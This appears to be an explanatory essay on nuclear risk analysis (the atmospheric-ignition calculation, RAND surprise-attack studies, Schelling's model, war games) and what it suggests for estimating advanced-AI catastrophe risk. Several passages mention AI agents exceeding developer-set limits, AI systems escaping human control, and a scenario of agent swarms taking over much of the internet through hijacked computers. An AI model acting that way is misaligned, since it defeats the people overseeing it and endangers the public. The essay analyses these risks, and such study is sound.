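# What nuclear risk analysis can teach about judging the risk of advanced AI

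## The problem of estimating a catastrophe that has not happened

Nuclear risk analysis is the study of how likely nuclear accidents and nuclear wars are, and how much harm they would do. It began in the 1940s with the first atomic weapons. Physicists, reactor engineers, military planners and political scientists have all worked on it, often on events that had never occurred. There has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, so analysts can't estimate the risk of one by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires.

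People who study advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems, including those that act on their own through software tools) now face a similar difficulty. Some of them fear a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a major nuclear war or worse, but no AI system has caused one. Nuclear analysts have been making this kind of estimate for about eighty years, sometimes poorly. Their experience is relevant to how far an estimate of AI risk can be trusted.

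### Three nuclear risks

The phrase "nuclear risk" covers three dangers that people often confuse: the accidental detonation of a weapon, a reactor accident and a nuclear war.

In an accidental detonation, a bomb or warhead explodes unintentionally, for instance in a fire or an aircraft crash. The direct harm comes from a single weapon, but one weapon can destroy much of a city and kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that the US Congress ordered.

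In a reactor accident, the fuel overheats and radioactive material may escape from the plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides the analysis of such accidents into three levels: how often accidents damage the reactor core, how often radioactive material then gets out, and what harm follows. Serious accidents have happened, including Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, so analysts have at least a few cases to count.

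Nuclear war depends on what governments and officers decide, often in a hurry and with bad information. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for helping invent public-key cryptography, has worked on nuclear risk since the 1980s. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he points out that a reactor's cooling pump either works or has failed, whereas crises come in every degree of severity, and it is often hard to tell which of two was more dangerous.

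The three dangers can overlap. The National Academies include accidents among seven classes of scenario that might lead to nuclear war. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, counts an accidental detonation as nuclear weapon use, because any use could draw in the major nuclear states. Hellman's estimates are for a major nuclear war. A probability of nuclear weapon use as Scouras defines it should therefore be higher than a probability of Hellman's major war, even if the two men agree about everything else. An estimate is nearly useless if the reader doesn't know which event it covers.

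There has never been a nuclear war between nuclear-armed states. When the United States used atomic bombs against Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, no other state had such weapons. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a war in 1999, but did not use them. The National Academies conclude that the 1945 bombings offer only limited information about either the likelihood or the consequences of a conflict with modern weapons.

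### Risk as the answer to three questions

Nuclear and AI analysts have both adopted a definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick (1981). *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* treats a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be if it did happen.

The answers fill a table. Each row holds a scenario *s* (a described sequence of events that leads from present conditions to an outcome), its probability *p* and a measure of its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of rows:

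R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick object to shortening the definition of risk to "probability times consequence", as many people do. An accident that kills ten people and has a one-in-ten chance of happening each year gives one expected death a year. So does a war that kills a hundred million and has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance each year, yet hardly anyone would regard the two as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. Scouras also rejects the product for nuclear war, because it hides the difference between an unlikely war between states and a likelier but smaller terrorist attack.

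The third question is hard to answer. According to the National Academies, analysts know a good deal about the immediate injuries and deaths that a nuclear weapon causes, but much less about fires, damage to modern cities, effects on the climate, or what survivors and governments would do next. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* classifies nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk but not as an existential one, a term usually reserved for threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Other writers readily call nuclear war existential.

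Critics of early reactor studies raised a more basic objection, that no finite list can cover every possible scenario, and the dangerous one may be one that nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point but denied that it counted against reactors in particular, because an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They proposed adding a row to the table for "other" scenarios, with its own probability. Analysts always have one piece of evidence about that row, which is that nothing in it has happened yet, or they would have listed it separately. The extra row makes the omission visible but does not determine the probability, and where the record is short, the estimate will come mostly from what the analyst believed beforehand.

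### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

An estimate of how likely a catastrophe is mixes two kinds of uncertainty, which the National Academies ask analysts to keep apart. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation, which would remain even if the analyst understood the system perfectly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the analyst's lack of knowledge, and further study can reduce it.

Nobody can do better than even odds on the next toss of a fair coin, however long they study it. If somebody may have bent the coin, there is also doubt about how often it lands heads, and a few hundred tosses would remove most of that doubt. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which is how often an event would occur if one could run the same situation many times, from probability, which is a degree of belief. An analyst who is unsure of the frequency can express that uncertainty by spreading probability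 over several possible frequencies.

Because probability in this sense depends on what a person knows, two people can honestly give different figures for the same situation. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles whose enemies had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If anyone had asked him whether it was risky to reach for his mail, he would have said no, because he didn't know about the snake.

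Disagreement about the probability of nuclear war comes mostly from lack of knowledge. Hellman's best estimate of the annual probability is about 1%, and he thinks the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 0.3% to 3%. At any of those rates, whether a war happens in a given year is a matter of chance, but the tenfold range reflects what he does not know.

### How an annual probability adds up

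The National Academies add a fourth question to Kaplan and Garrick's three, asking what period the estimate covers. The probability of nuclear war has no meaning without a specified period, and analysts commonly use a year.

Suppose the annual probability of an event is *p* and does not change. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p. The chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one event in that period is

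1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Hellman takes 85 years as the expected lifetime of a child born today. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of no war in 85 years is 0.99⁸⁵, or about 43%, so the child has about a 57% chance of experiencing one. If the risk is 0.01% a year, that chance is less than 1%.

| Annual probability | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 85 years | Years until the odds are even |
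|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.8% | about 6,900 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% | about 690 |
| 0.3% | 3% | 23% | about 230 |
| 1% | 10% | 57% | 69 |
| 3% | 26% | 92% | 23 |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 7 |

Hellman's range of 0.3% to 3% a year implies a lifetime risk of between about one in four and near certainty. Even so, a rough estimate can be useful. Showing that the true annual figure was nearer 0.01% than 1% would have changed the argument about nuclear weapons, even if the exact figure remained unknown.

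The assumption of a constant rate is plainly false historically. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in the 66 years after 1955, though it made up only 0.13% of that time. He keeps the assumption because nobody knows when the next such month will come. When probabilities are small, the assumption causes little error because quiet and dangerous years can be averaged. A lasting change in the average, after a new technology or treaty, is a more serious problem.

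Uncertainty about the annual rate also changes the cumulative probability. If an analyst thinks rates of 2% and 0.01% a year are equally likely, the average rate is about 1%. A constant 1% rate gives the 57% in the table over 85 years, but the two possible rates give 82% and 0.8%, which average about 41%.

People who agree that the danger of nuclear war is too great still disagree about whether to put a number on it. *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021) sets out both positions. Hellman starts with two figures that nobody would defend. A risk of 1% a day would make war almost certain within a year, while at one in a million per year deterrence could be expected to last about a million years. He then narrows the range to between 0.1% and 10% a year. Ten percent seems too high after some sixty years without nuclear use, and 0.1% seems too low because a thousand years of present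 policy would produce roughly ten more crises like that of 1962. The upper limit is better supported, since at 10% a year the chance of going sixty years without nuclear use would be about 0.2%. The lower limit depends on how close to war one thinks such crises come, which is a large part of what people disagree about.

Cerf answers that numbers confuse many people and that advocates can use them to support any conclusion. He thinks the known cases of sheer luck make the case without numbers, and he considers any risk of a global nuclear exchange unacceptable. His warning about false precision is fair, but it gives little help to an official who must choose among safety measures and can't afford them all.

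### The AI outcomes at issue

This section considers two kinds of AI catastrophe. In a loss of control, AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who can no longer stop or correct them. In misuse for mass harm, people deliberately use AI to do damage on a very large scale, for example by creating a biological weapon or attacking the computer systems that a society depends on. As of October 2026, there is no catastrophe of either kind on record, but there are incidents, including some in which AI agents went beyond the limits their developers had set.

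In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply Kaplan and Garrick's questions directly to AI and find that most published estimates do not fully answer them. Developers mainly measure what a model can do. A capability is a source of danger, but the risk also depends on who uses the model, against what target, and which safeguards they have to get past. They also judge that the uncertainty about advanced AI comes largely from lack of knowledge. There is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot examine the models, and developers themselves do not fully understand how a trained system works inside. More study could in principle reduce this uncertainty, but Touzet and colleagues expect much of it to persist as long as developers build AI the way they do now.

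### Six kinds of evidence and three tests

Nuclear analysts have used six kinds of evidence. Calculations from physical theory can show whether an event is possible, as when physicists in the 1940s asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Scenarios and war games trace how a crisis might grow into a war and have people make the decisions. In probabilistic risk assessment, the standard method for reactors, engineers break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine them. Accident counts compare the number of accidents with the years of operation, and even a count of zero is informative. Near misses are events that went only part of the way toward a catastrophe. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them.

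Hellman uses the Concorde airliner to show why counting past crashes is not enough to judge risk. Until July 2000, no passenger had died in a Concorde crash, so it looked safer than any ordinary jet. Then one crashed, and because Concordes had made so few flights, that single crash made the type statistically the most dangerous. The crash began when a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank. Concorde's tyres had long been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a tank. Studying these partial failures could have revealed the danger before any Concorde crashed.

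Three tests help to judge how far each kind of evidence can be trusted, for nuclear risk and for AI.

Estimating a probability by counting past events requires many similar events. For nuclear war, the National Academies find little direct evidence of any kind, so analysts often have only expert opinion. Evidence is easier to get for narrower questions. For example, an engineer can test a radiation detector at a border crossing to find out how reliably it works.

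An estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is hard to check before the harm occurs, whereas a weather forecaster learns every day whether it rained. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar published a survey of specialists on the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The seventy-nine answers, which Scouras reproduces, ranged from 0 to 100%. No such attack occurred in those ten years, which is compatible with every answer except 100%.

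Past data are useful for estimating future risk if the thing under study stays the same for long enough. Last year's pump failure rate, for example, is useful if next year's pumps are alike. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the second report of the same project, warns that adversaries, technologies and preferences all change, and recommends that analysts allow for this. Hellman claims only that his 1% estimate might hold for the next several decades. Touzet and colleagues expect AI to change so quickly that modellers will have to keep revising their estimates as new evaluations and incidents come in.

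## Calculations from physical theory

During the Second World War, physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, asked whether such a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium or plutonium. Light nuclei can also release energy by fusing into heavier ones. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they normally fuse only at very high temperatures, where they move fast enough to collide despite the repulsion.

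In 1942 a group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how a bomb might work. Edward Teller suggested that a fission explosion might heat the air enough for its nitrogen to fuse. If each reaction heated the surrounding nitrogen enough to cause more reactions, the burning would spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to travel by train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked on the problem. He told Horgan in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*) that he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

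Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody at that stage had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not call ignition impossible. They exploded the first bomb in July 1945, in the Trinity test in New Mexico. That October, Teller wrote to his colleague Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

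### The 1946 report, step by step

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in August 1946, a year after the test, in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. They compared how fast fusion in hot air releases energy with how fast the air loses it. If the release is faster, the burning can spread, and otherwise it dies out.

Konopinski and his colleagues began with the energy gained. Nitrogen is the main component of air, and its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen, so the reaction they feared most was between two nitrogen nuclei. The most energetic likely result is a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Other outcomes release less, but they credited every reaction with the full 17.7 MeV. They also assumed that two nuclei would fuse whenever they came close enough to touch. Their stated policy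 was to exaggerate the danger where the physics was doubtful. Since an explosion over the sea could fill the air with steam, they checked nitrogen's reactions with hydrogen too, and found that these would add little.

The next step was to calculate the energy lost. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them. When an electron swerves near a nucleus, it gives off X-rays called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy out of the burning region without heating more nitrogen.

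Konopinski and his colleagues called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

*Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the calculation. If the ratio of losses to gains is above 1, the reaction can't sustain itself. The losses were thousands of times the gains at lower temperatures, but the ratio fell as the air got hotter and reached its lowest value, about 1.6, at around 10 MeV, or roughly a hundred billion degrees.

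A 60% margin is thin for a calculation meant to rule out igniting the atmosphere. The rest of the safety case was that no bomb could heat enough air to the dangerous temperature. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air, so a much smaller hot region would lose its energy to the cold air around it. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to the dangerous temperature. The forum post estimates that this would take about a hundred million times the energy of the Trinity bomb. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees. A ball of air that large would also lose energy faster than the basic calculation assumed, because X-rays would pick up more energy from the electrons on their way out.

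Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still could not rule out "some other less simple mode of burning" that might continue where the simple one would stop. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They wanted more work on the subject because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

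Some of that support came in the early 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, later recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke recount that fusion proved less likely than the 1946 calculation had assumed. The physicists who made that calculation had intended any error to be in that direction.

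### The limit attributed to Compton

Popular accounts often add that Compton put a figure on the risk he would accept. The story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, based on an interview with him. Writers who retell it disagree about what he told her. In Horgan's version, Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds of runaway fusion were "slightly less" than one in three million. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he decided that the project should proceed only if the chance was below three in a million. The second figure is nine times the first, and it is a limit set in advance rather than an estimate of the risk.

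There are reasons to doubt both versions. Bethe wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. Many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. This led Philip Ball, who wrote the Nautilus article, to wonder how much of the interview took place.

Neither figure follows from the 1946 report, which contains no numerical probability of ignition. A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of energies. To turn it into a probability, somebody would have to estimate how likely the inputs were to be wrong by enough to bring the factor down to 1, and how much hotter than expected the bomb might be. Reactor regulators later adopted numerical safety limits, but Buck's article is poor evidence that the Manhattan Project had one.

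Bethe's view was that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Time magazine reported that he called it "extremely unlikely" when he testified to the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee. This more cautious wording better describes what physicists could have known in July 1945, before anyone had measured the reaction.

### Castle Bravo

Physicists of similar ability, working with much of the same theory, got another calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific in the Castle Bravo test. Its designers expected a yield of four to six megatons, equivalent to four to six million tons of TNT. The yield was about fourteen megatons, according to press reports from that April cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*. The explosion was roughly 2.3 to 3.5 times as powerful as expected, and the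 scientists' instruments could not record its full effects.

A similar error in the ignition study would have eliminated the safety factor of 1.6. It would have made almost no difference to the other part of the argument, where the bomb fell short by a factor of a hundred million, because ordinary mistakes are too small to close a gap that large.

The two calculations also had different purposes. Castle Bravo's designers were trying to predict what would happen, and their prediction could be wrong in either direction. Konopinski and his colleagues were trying to find the worst that could happen, so they only had to make sure that any errors overstated the danger. This is usually easier if the analyst has considered every process that matters, but omitting one can invalidate either kind of calculation.

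### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine how such mistakes affect estimates of very small probabilities. When an expert calculates the chance of a catastrophe, the result is the chance given that the expert's argument is sound. But the underlying theory may be wrong, or the expert may have applied it to a poor model of the problem or made an arithmetic error. If such a flaw is much more likely than the calculated chance of catastrophe, the calculation isn't a reliable estimate of the risk.

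Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The published estimate is P(X|A) alone.

Suppose that an analyst claims a risk of 1 in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if it did. The total is

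(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the claimed risk, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Making the original calculation more precise would not help. Even if the analyst cut the claimed risk to 1 in a trillion, the total would stay at about 1 in 100,000.

The result depends heavily on the risk assigned to the case where the argument is flawed, and that risk is also the hardest of the three numbers to justify. The table varies it and keeps the other two fixed.

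| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Compared with the claimed 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million | 100 times |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million | twice |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | the same |

The figure in the first column should be the probability a sensible person would assign after learning that the argument had failed, given all the other evidence. A mistake in the proof that a bridge is safe, for example, does not make the bridge likely to fall. For atmospheric ignition, there is a good deal of other evidence. Bethe told Horgan that deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses far more easily than nitrogen, proved very difficult to ignite with an atomic bomb even when people were trying. Given this evidence, 1 in 100 looks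 much too high. A very low figure is harder to defend for a technology with no such background knowledge.

The problem is most obvious where the claimed probability is almost zero. Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case because some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. If his argument had only a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and the danger in that case were only one in a billion, the total would be 10⁻¹⁵, which is 10²⁵ times his figure. A probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ assumes that the theory is right and has been applied correctly, and nobody can be that sure of both.

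One way to lower the risk the formula gives is to find a second argument. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The total in the worked example then drops from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 90 million. The improvement is much smaller if both arguments depend on the same measurements or if the same people checked them.

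A different reply is that the reasoning would forbid almost anything. There is always some chance that an argument is flawed, so anyone could block an experiment by naming a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger demands a man's wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing it over. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment in public debate, includes the response that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are far from tiny. This answers the charge that AI warnings rely on minute probabilities, but it does not show that the claimed probabilities are right, because the arguments behind them may also be flawed.

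### Calls for a similar calculation in AI

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students proposed that AI developers calculate a "Compton constant". They define it as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to the Guardian report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. The comparison relies on the version of Buck's story in which Compton calculated odds of slightly less than one in three million.

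Tegmark told reporters that it was not enough for companies to say they felt good about their systems. He also wants several companies to agree on a standard way to calculate the Compton constant, which he thinks would create political pressure to act on it. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI could pose a threat to humanity. Posing a threat is broader than escaping control, so the 90% may not be a value of the Compton constant.

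Asking a developer for a number has some merit even if nobody can yet calculate it well. The developer would have to state which event it meant and which assumptions it had made, and others could then challenge them. But a number named after Compton could suggest a physical calculation when it was only a judgment.

By 2026 people were using the ignition story to support opposite conclusions about AI. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the "Pacing the Frontier" petition that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway. He feared that competition with China would lead to similar risks with AI. The LessWrong post rebuts that history on the ground that the physicists had ruled out the danger before the test.

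In September 2026 the Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* presented the same physicists as a model for people who warn about AI. Its example of an extraordinary claim came from a 12 September essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. Amodei raised the possibility that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet, using a network of hijacked computers. The article accepts that such possibilities deserve serious investigation. It objects that once extinction appears on one side of a calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other side seems tolerable, even though the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability. Most people also have to trust the developers, because they cannot assess the most capable models themselves.

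Those are reasonable complaints, and a warning that gives a date should come with evidence that outsiders can examine. But the Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for putting the burden of proof on the people who give the warning, because nobody required Teller to prove that the atmosphere would burn. His colleagues set out to show that it would not, and in the 1946 report they assumed the worse case wherever a point was in doubt. The same standard would require AI developers to show that a system could not cause the catastrophe, even on assumptions chosen to make it more likely.

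### The missing theory

Probably no developer could meet that standard today. The ignition study was possible because physicists knew what air consists of, could list the reactions that mattered, and could set an upper limit on how often nuclei would fuse. They could also rely on the conservation of energy, which holds in every explosion, including kinds no one has tested.

Developers cannot make equivalent calculations for a trained AI system. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers set up a training procedure, which adjusts billions or trillions of numerical values until the system performs well on data, rather than designing its internal workings piece by piece. Nobody therefore has a blueprint from which to deduce how the system will behave in a new situation. They quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, who consider the present understanding of such models closer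 to that of growing brains or biological cells than to that of aeroplanes or power plants. Research on what happens inside the models has so far produced limited results. Laboratory tests are also unlikely to establish how a system will behave elsewhere, or when it interacts with users and other systems.

Physical limits still apply to parts of the problem. An AI system needs chips and electricity, for example, so an analyst could try to calculate how many copies of it could run on a given set of machines. That would put an upper limit on one step in a scenario, but it would not show what the copies would do.

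*Big Bang, Low Bar* defends estimating the risk anyway, and compares the situation to that of the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. They had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgment. When a decision can't be avoided, doing nothing is one of the options, and it needs an estimate as much as the others do. This is a good reason to use rough estimates, though the *Challenger* engineers at least had a machine that people had designed part by part.

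The formula from *Probing the Improbable* shows how the lack of an established theory weakens a risk estimate. Suppose a developer calculated a Compton constant of one in three million. Without an established theory, it would be generous to assume only a 1 in 5 chance of a serious flaw in the calculation. If the risk given a flaw were 1 in 100, the total risk would be about 1 in 500, and the developer's own figure would contribute almost nothing to it. The same applies to high estimates. Suppose an analyst thinks an argument for a 90% risk has a 1 in 5 chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 5%. The analyst's overall estimate should then be 22%. In both cases the answer depends mainly on how far the analyst trusts the argument and on what the analyst would believe without it.

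Touzet and colleagues want researchers to change the technology as well as the estimates. They call for AI systems with components whose behaviour developers can verify by mathematical proof, so that developers could give firm guarantees about the most severe risks, as engineers do in other industries. Such a proof would still cover only the situations that the developers had managed to describe.

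## Scenarios and war games

Physical calculations could not show whether the Soviet Union would attack the United States, or whether a crisis would end in nuclear war, so American strategists in the 1950s described possible attacks in detail and worked out the results. Later they also had officials act out whole crises.

### RAND's studies of surprise attack

The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, began studying the safety of American bombers for the US Air Force in 1951. Many people then believed that having more or better bombers than the Soviet Union was enough to deter an attack. RAND's analysts asked how many of the bombers would survive one. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared possible bases partly by how many bombers the enemy would probably destroy on the ground.

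RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) gave more attention to bases inside the United States. A team of engineers, physicists, meteorologists and Air Force officers used maps to plan Soviet attacks, working out routes, altitudes and winds for forces of 56 to many hundreds of bombers. In one attack set in 1956, 148 bombers, only about a fifth of the estimated Soviet bomber force, fly in at about 1,000 feet along routes with little radar cover. They explode 102 bombs over their targets and destroy 95% of the American aircraft.

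So few bombers could do so much damage because the American force was concentrated at a few places, where one attacking aircraft could destroy 65 others on the ground. The average warning was about 30 minutes, but most American bombers needed many hours to get ready for combat. The team also tried a version in which somebody spots the attackers four hours early. Most of the American aircraft then take off, but at most 12% are ready to fight, and a second wave bombs the airfields where the rest would have to land. A planned radar line across the far north would not have solved the problem, because by 1960 a Soviet bomber that refuelled once could fly around the end of the line and reach Omaha by way of Mexico.

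Some of the highest-level American war games had not shown any of this. In those games the Soviet attack devastated the United States, but American bombers still struck back, and officials found the result reassuring. RAND attributed the result to how the games were set up. The designers had fixed the amount of warning beforehand, and to give the defenders practice, they often sent the attackers straight at defences that a sensible enemy would have gone around.

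The team recommended about fifty measures, including better warning and shelters for aircraft, which would cost about 5% of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. It did not estimate how likely a Soviet attack was. The 95% is the expected loss if the Soviet Union carried out that particular plan, so calculating the risk would also require the probability of such an attack.

RAND used Pearl Harbor to show how badly people can judge the chance of an attack. In November 1941, US Army staff officers thought a Japanese attack improbable because the hazards for Japan were too great. Japanese planners had been debating whether their odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60. Most of them favoured the lower figure, and Japan attacked anyway. Spies and radio intercepts could not settle whether an attack was coming either, because a government can call off its preparations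 until the last moment. "Perhaps" was the most positive answer intelligence officers could give when asked whether the Soviets were going to attack.

### Kahn's scenarios

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, studied what would happen before and after such an attack. His *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) set out a range of possible wars, from one that killed two million Americans to one that killed 160 million, and suggested how long the economy would take to recover from each. Many people thought of nuclear war as a single event that would end civilisation, but Kahn argued that a government that saw no difference between these outcomes would do nothing to make the less terrible ones more likely. In 1965 he published a "ladder" of 44 steps from a minor dispute to all-out war, which drew attention to the many points at which leaders might still stop.

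Kahn's scenarios made people consider possibilities they had preferred to ignore, but he had no data on how often a crisis moves from one step of his escalation ladder to the next. The ladder image also suggests that both sides can tell which step they are on.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how vulnerable weapons could make war more likely. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small chance of attack could grow because each side feared what the other feared, even if both were rational. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980, first published in 1960) compares the problem to a gunfight in which each man shoots because he expects the other to shoot in self-defence.

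His model gives each country three probabilities. A is the chance that it attacks deliberately. R is the chance that its warning system detects a real attack. B is the chance that the system gives a false alarm and the country attacks by mistake. The total chance that the country attacks is

A + B − AB

A more sensitive warning system raises R, but it also raises B. If one country makes its system more sensitive, the other is in greater danger of a mistaken attack and has a reason to do the same. Doing so increases the danger to the first country, and so on.

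A simplified example shows how the fear can build up. Suppose each country has a 1% chance of attacking deliberately over some period, plus a chance of attacking on a false alarm that rises by half a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. Each country's total chance of attacking then settles at about 2%. If the false-alarm chance rises by 0.9 points instead, the total settles at about 10%, and if it rises by a full point or more, the total never settles.

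Both countries would be safer with less sensitive warning systems. Schelling finds that they would do best with no warning system in the special case where they are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical systems. An agreement to reduce sensitivity would be hard to enforce, because a country can't observe how sure the other side's officers must be before they act.

His preferred remedy was to protect the weapons. If each country's forces could survive an attack and strike back, neither would gain much by attacking first, and neither would need to react quickly to an alarm that might be false. The United States could therefore be safer if Soviet missiles were protected from American attack. According to the National Academies, supporters of arms control accepted the argument, but both countries' armed forces kept seeking the ability to destroy the other's nuclear weapons.

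Schelling's model shows how a small probability can grow, but the analyst has to supply the value of A. The model does not determine whether the chance of deliberate attack is 1% or 0.01%. The National Academies add that studies of first-strike incentives consider only the forces and their readiness, not the many other reasons a government might have for going to war or avoiding it.

### Proud Prophet and other war games

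In the 1960s, analysts made more use of war games because they found it hard to judge whether a crisis would escalate. In a war game, people play the governments and commanders on each side, and umpires decide the results of their moves.

Proud Prophet, a secret exercise the Pentagon held in 1983, is among the best-known war games. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article by Frank Jones in the US Army War College's online journal War Room, describes how it went. Schelling came up with the idea and led the umpires, and several hundred people took part. The American side used real war plans. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the country's senior military officer, made the main decisions through stand-ins so that the other players wouldn't know they were involved.

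The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. Soviet and allied forces invaded, and when they started to break through, Weinberger ordered limited use of nuclear artillery. The Soviet side replied in kind. Both sides then used larger weapons across Europe. They explained their actions to each other over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. Weinberger finally ordered an all-out nuclear attack. The war killed half a billion people, although neither side's leaders had wanted it.

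In the game, the Soviet Union retaliated massively after a limited nuclear strike, though American planners had assumed it would accept a ceasefire. Paul Bracken, who wrote about the game, recalls that Weinberger and Vessey afterwards dropped several ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons and "launch on warning", firing missiles before the enemy's have landed.

Jones concludes that the Americans had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, but the game is weak evidence for that because Americans also played the Soviet side. They used Soviet war plans as US experts understood them, so the game could not show what the real Soviet leaders would have done. The official report on the game contains a more convincing finding, that signals one side thought simple and clear were hard for the other side to understand. If officials of the same government misread each other in a game, officials of hostile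 governments could easily do so in a war. The published version leaves out the detailed findings, and much of what outsiders know comes from participants' recollections.

Other exercises also ended in large nuclear wars, but not all of them are independent evidence. In NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983, a limited nuclear strike failed to stop the enemy, and commanders went on to a much wider one. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes the exercise as practice in releasing nuclear weapons. An exercise with that purpose has to reach nuclear use, however likely that would be in a real war.

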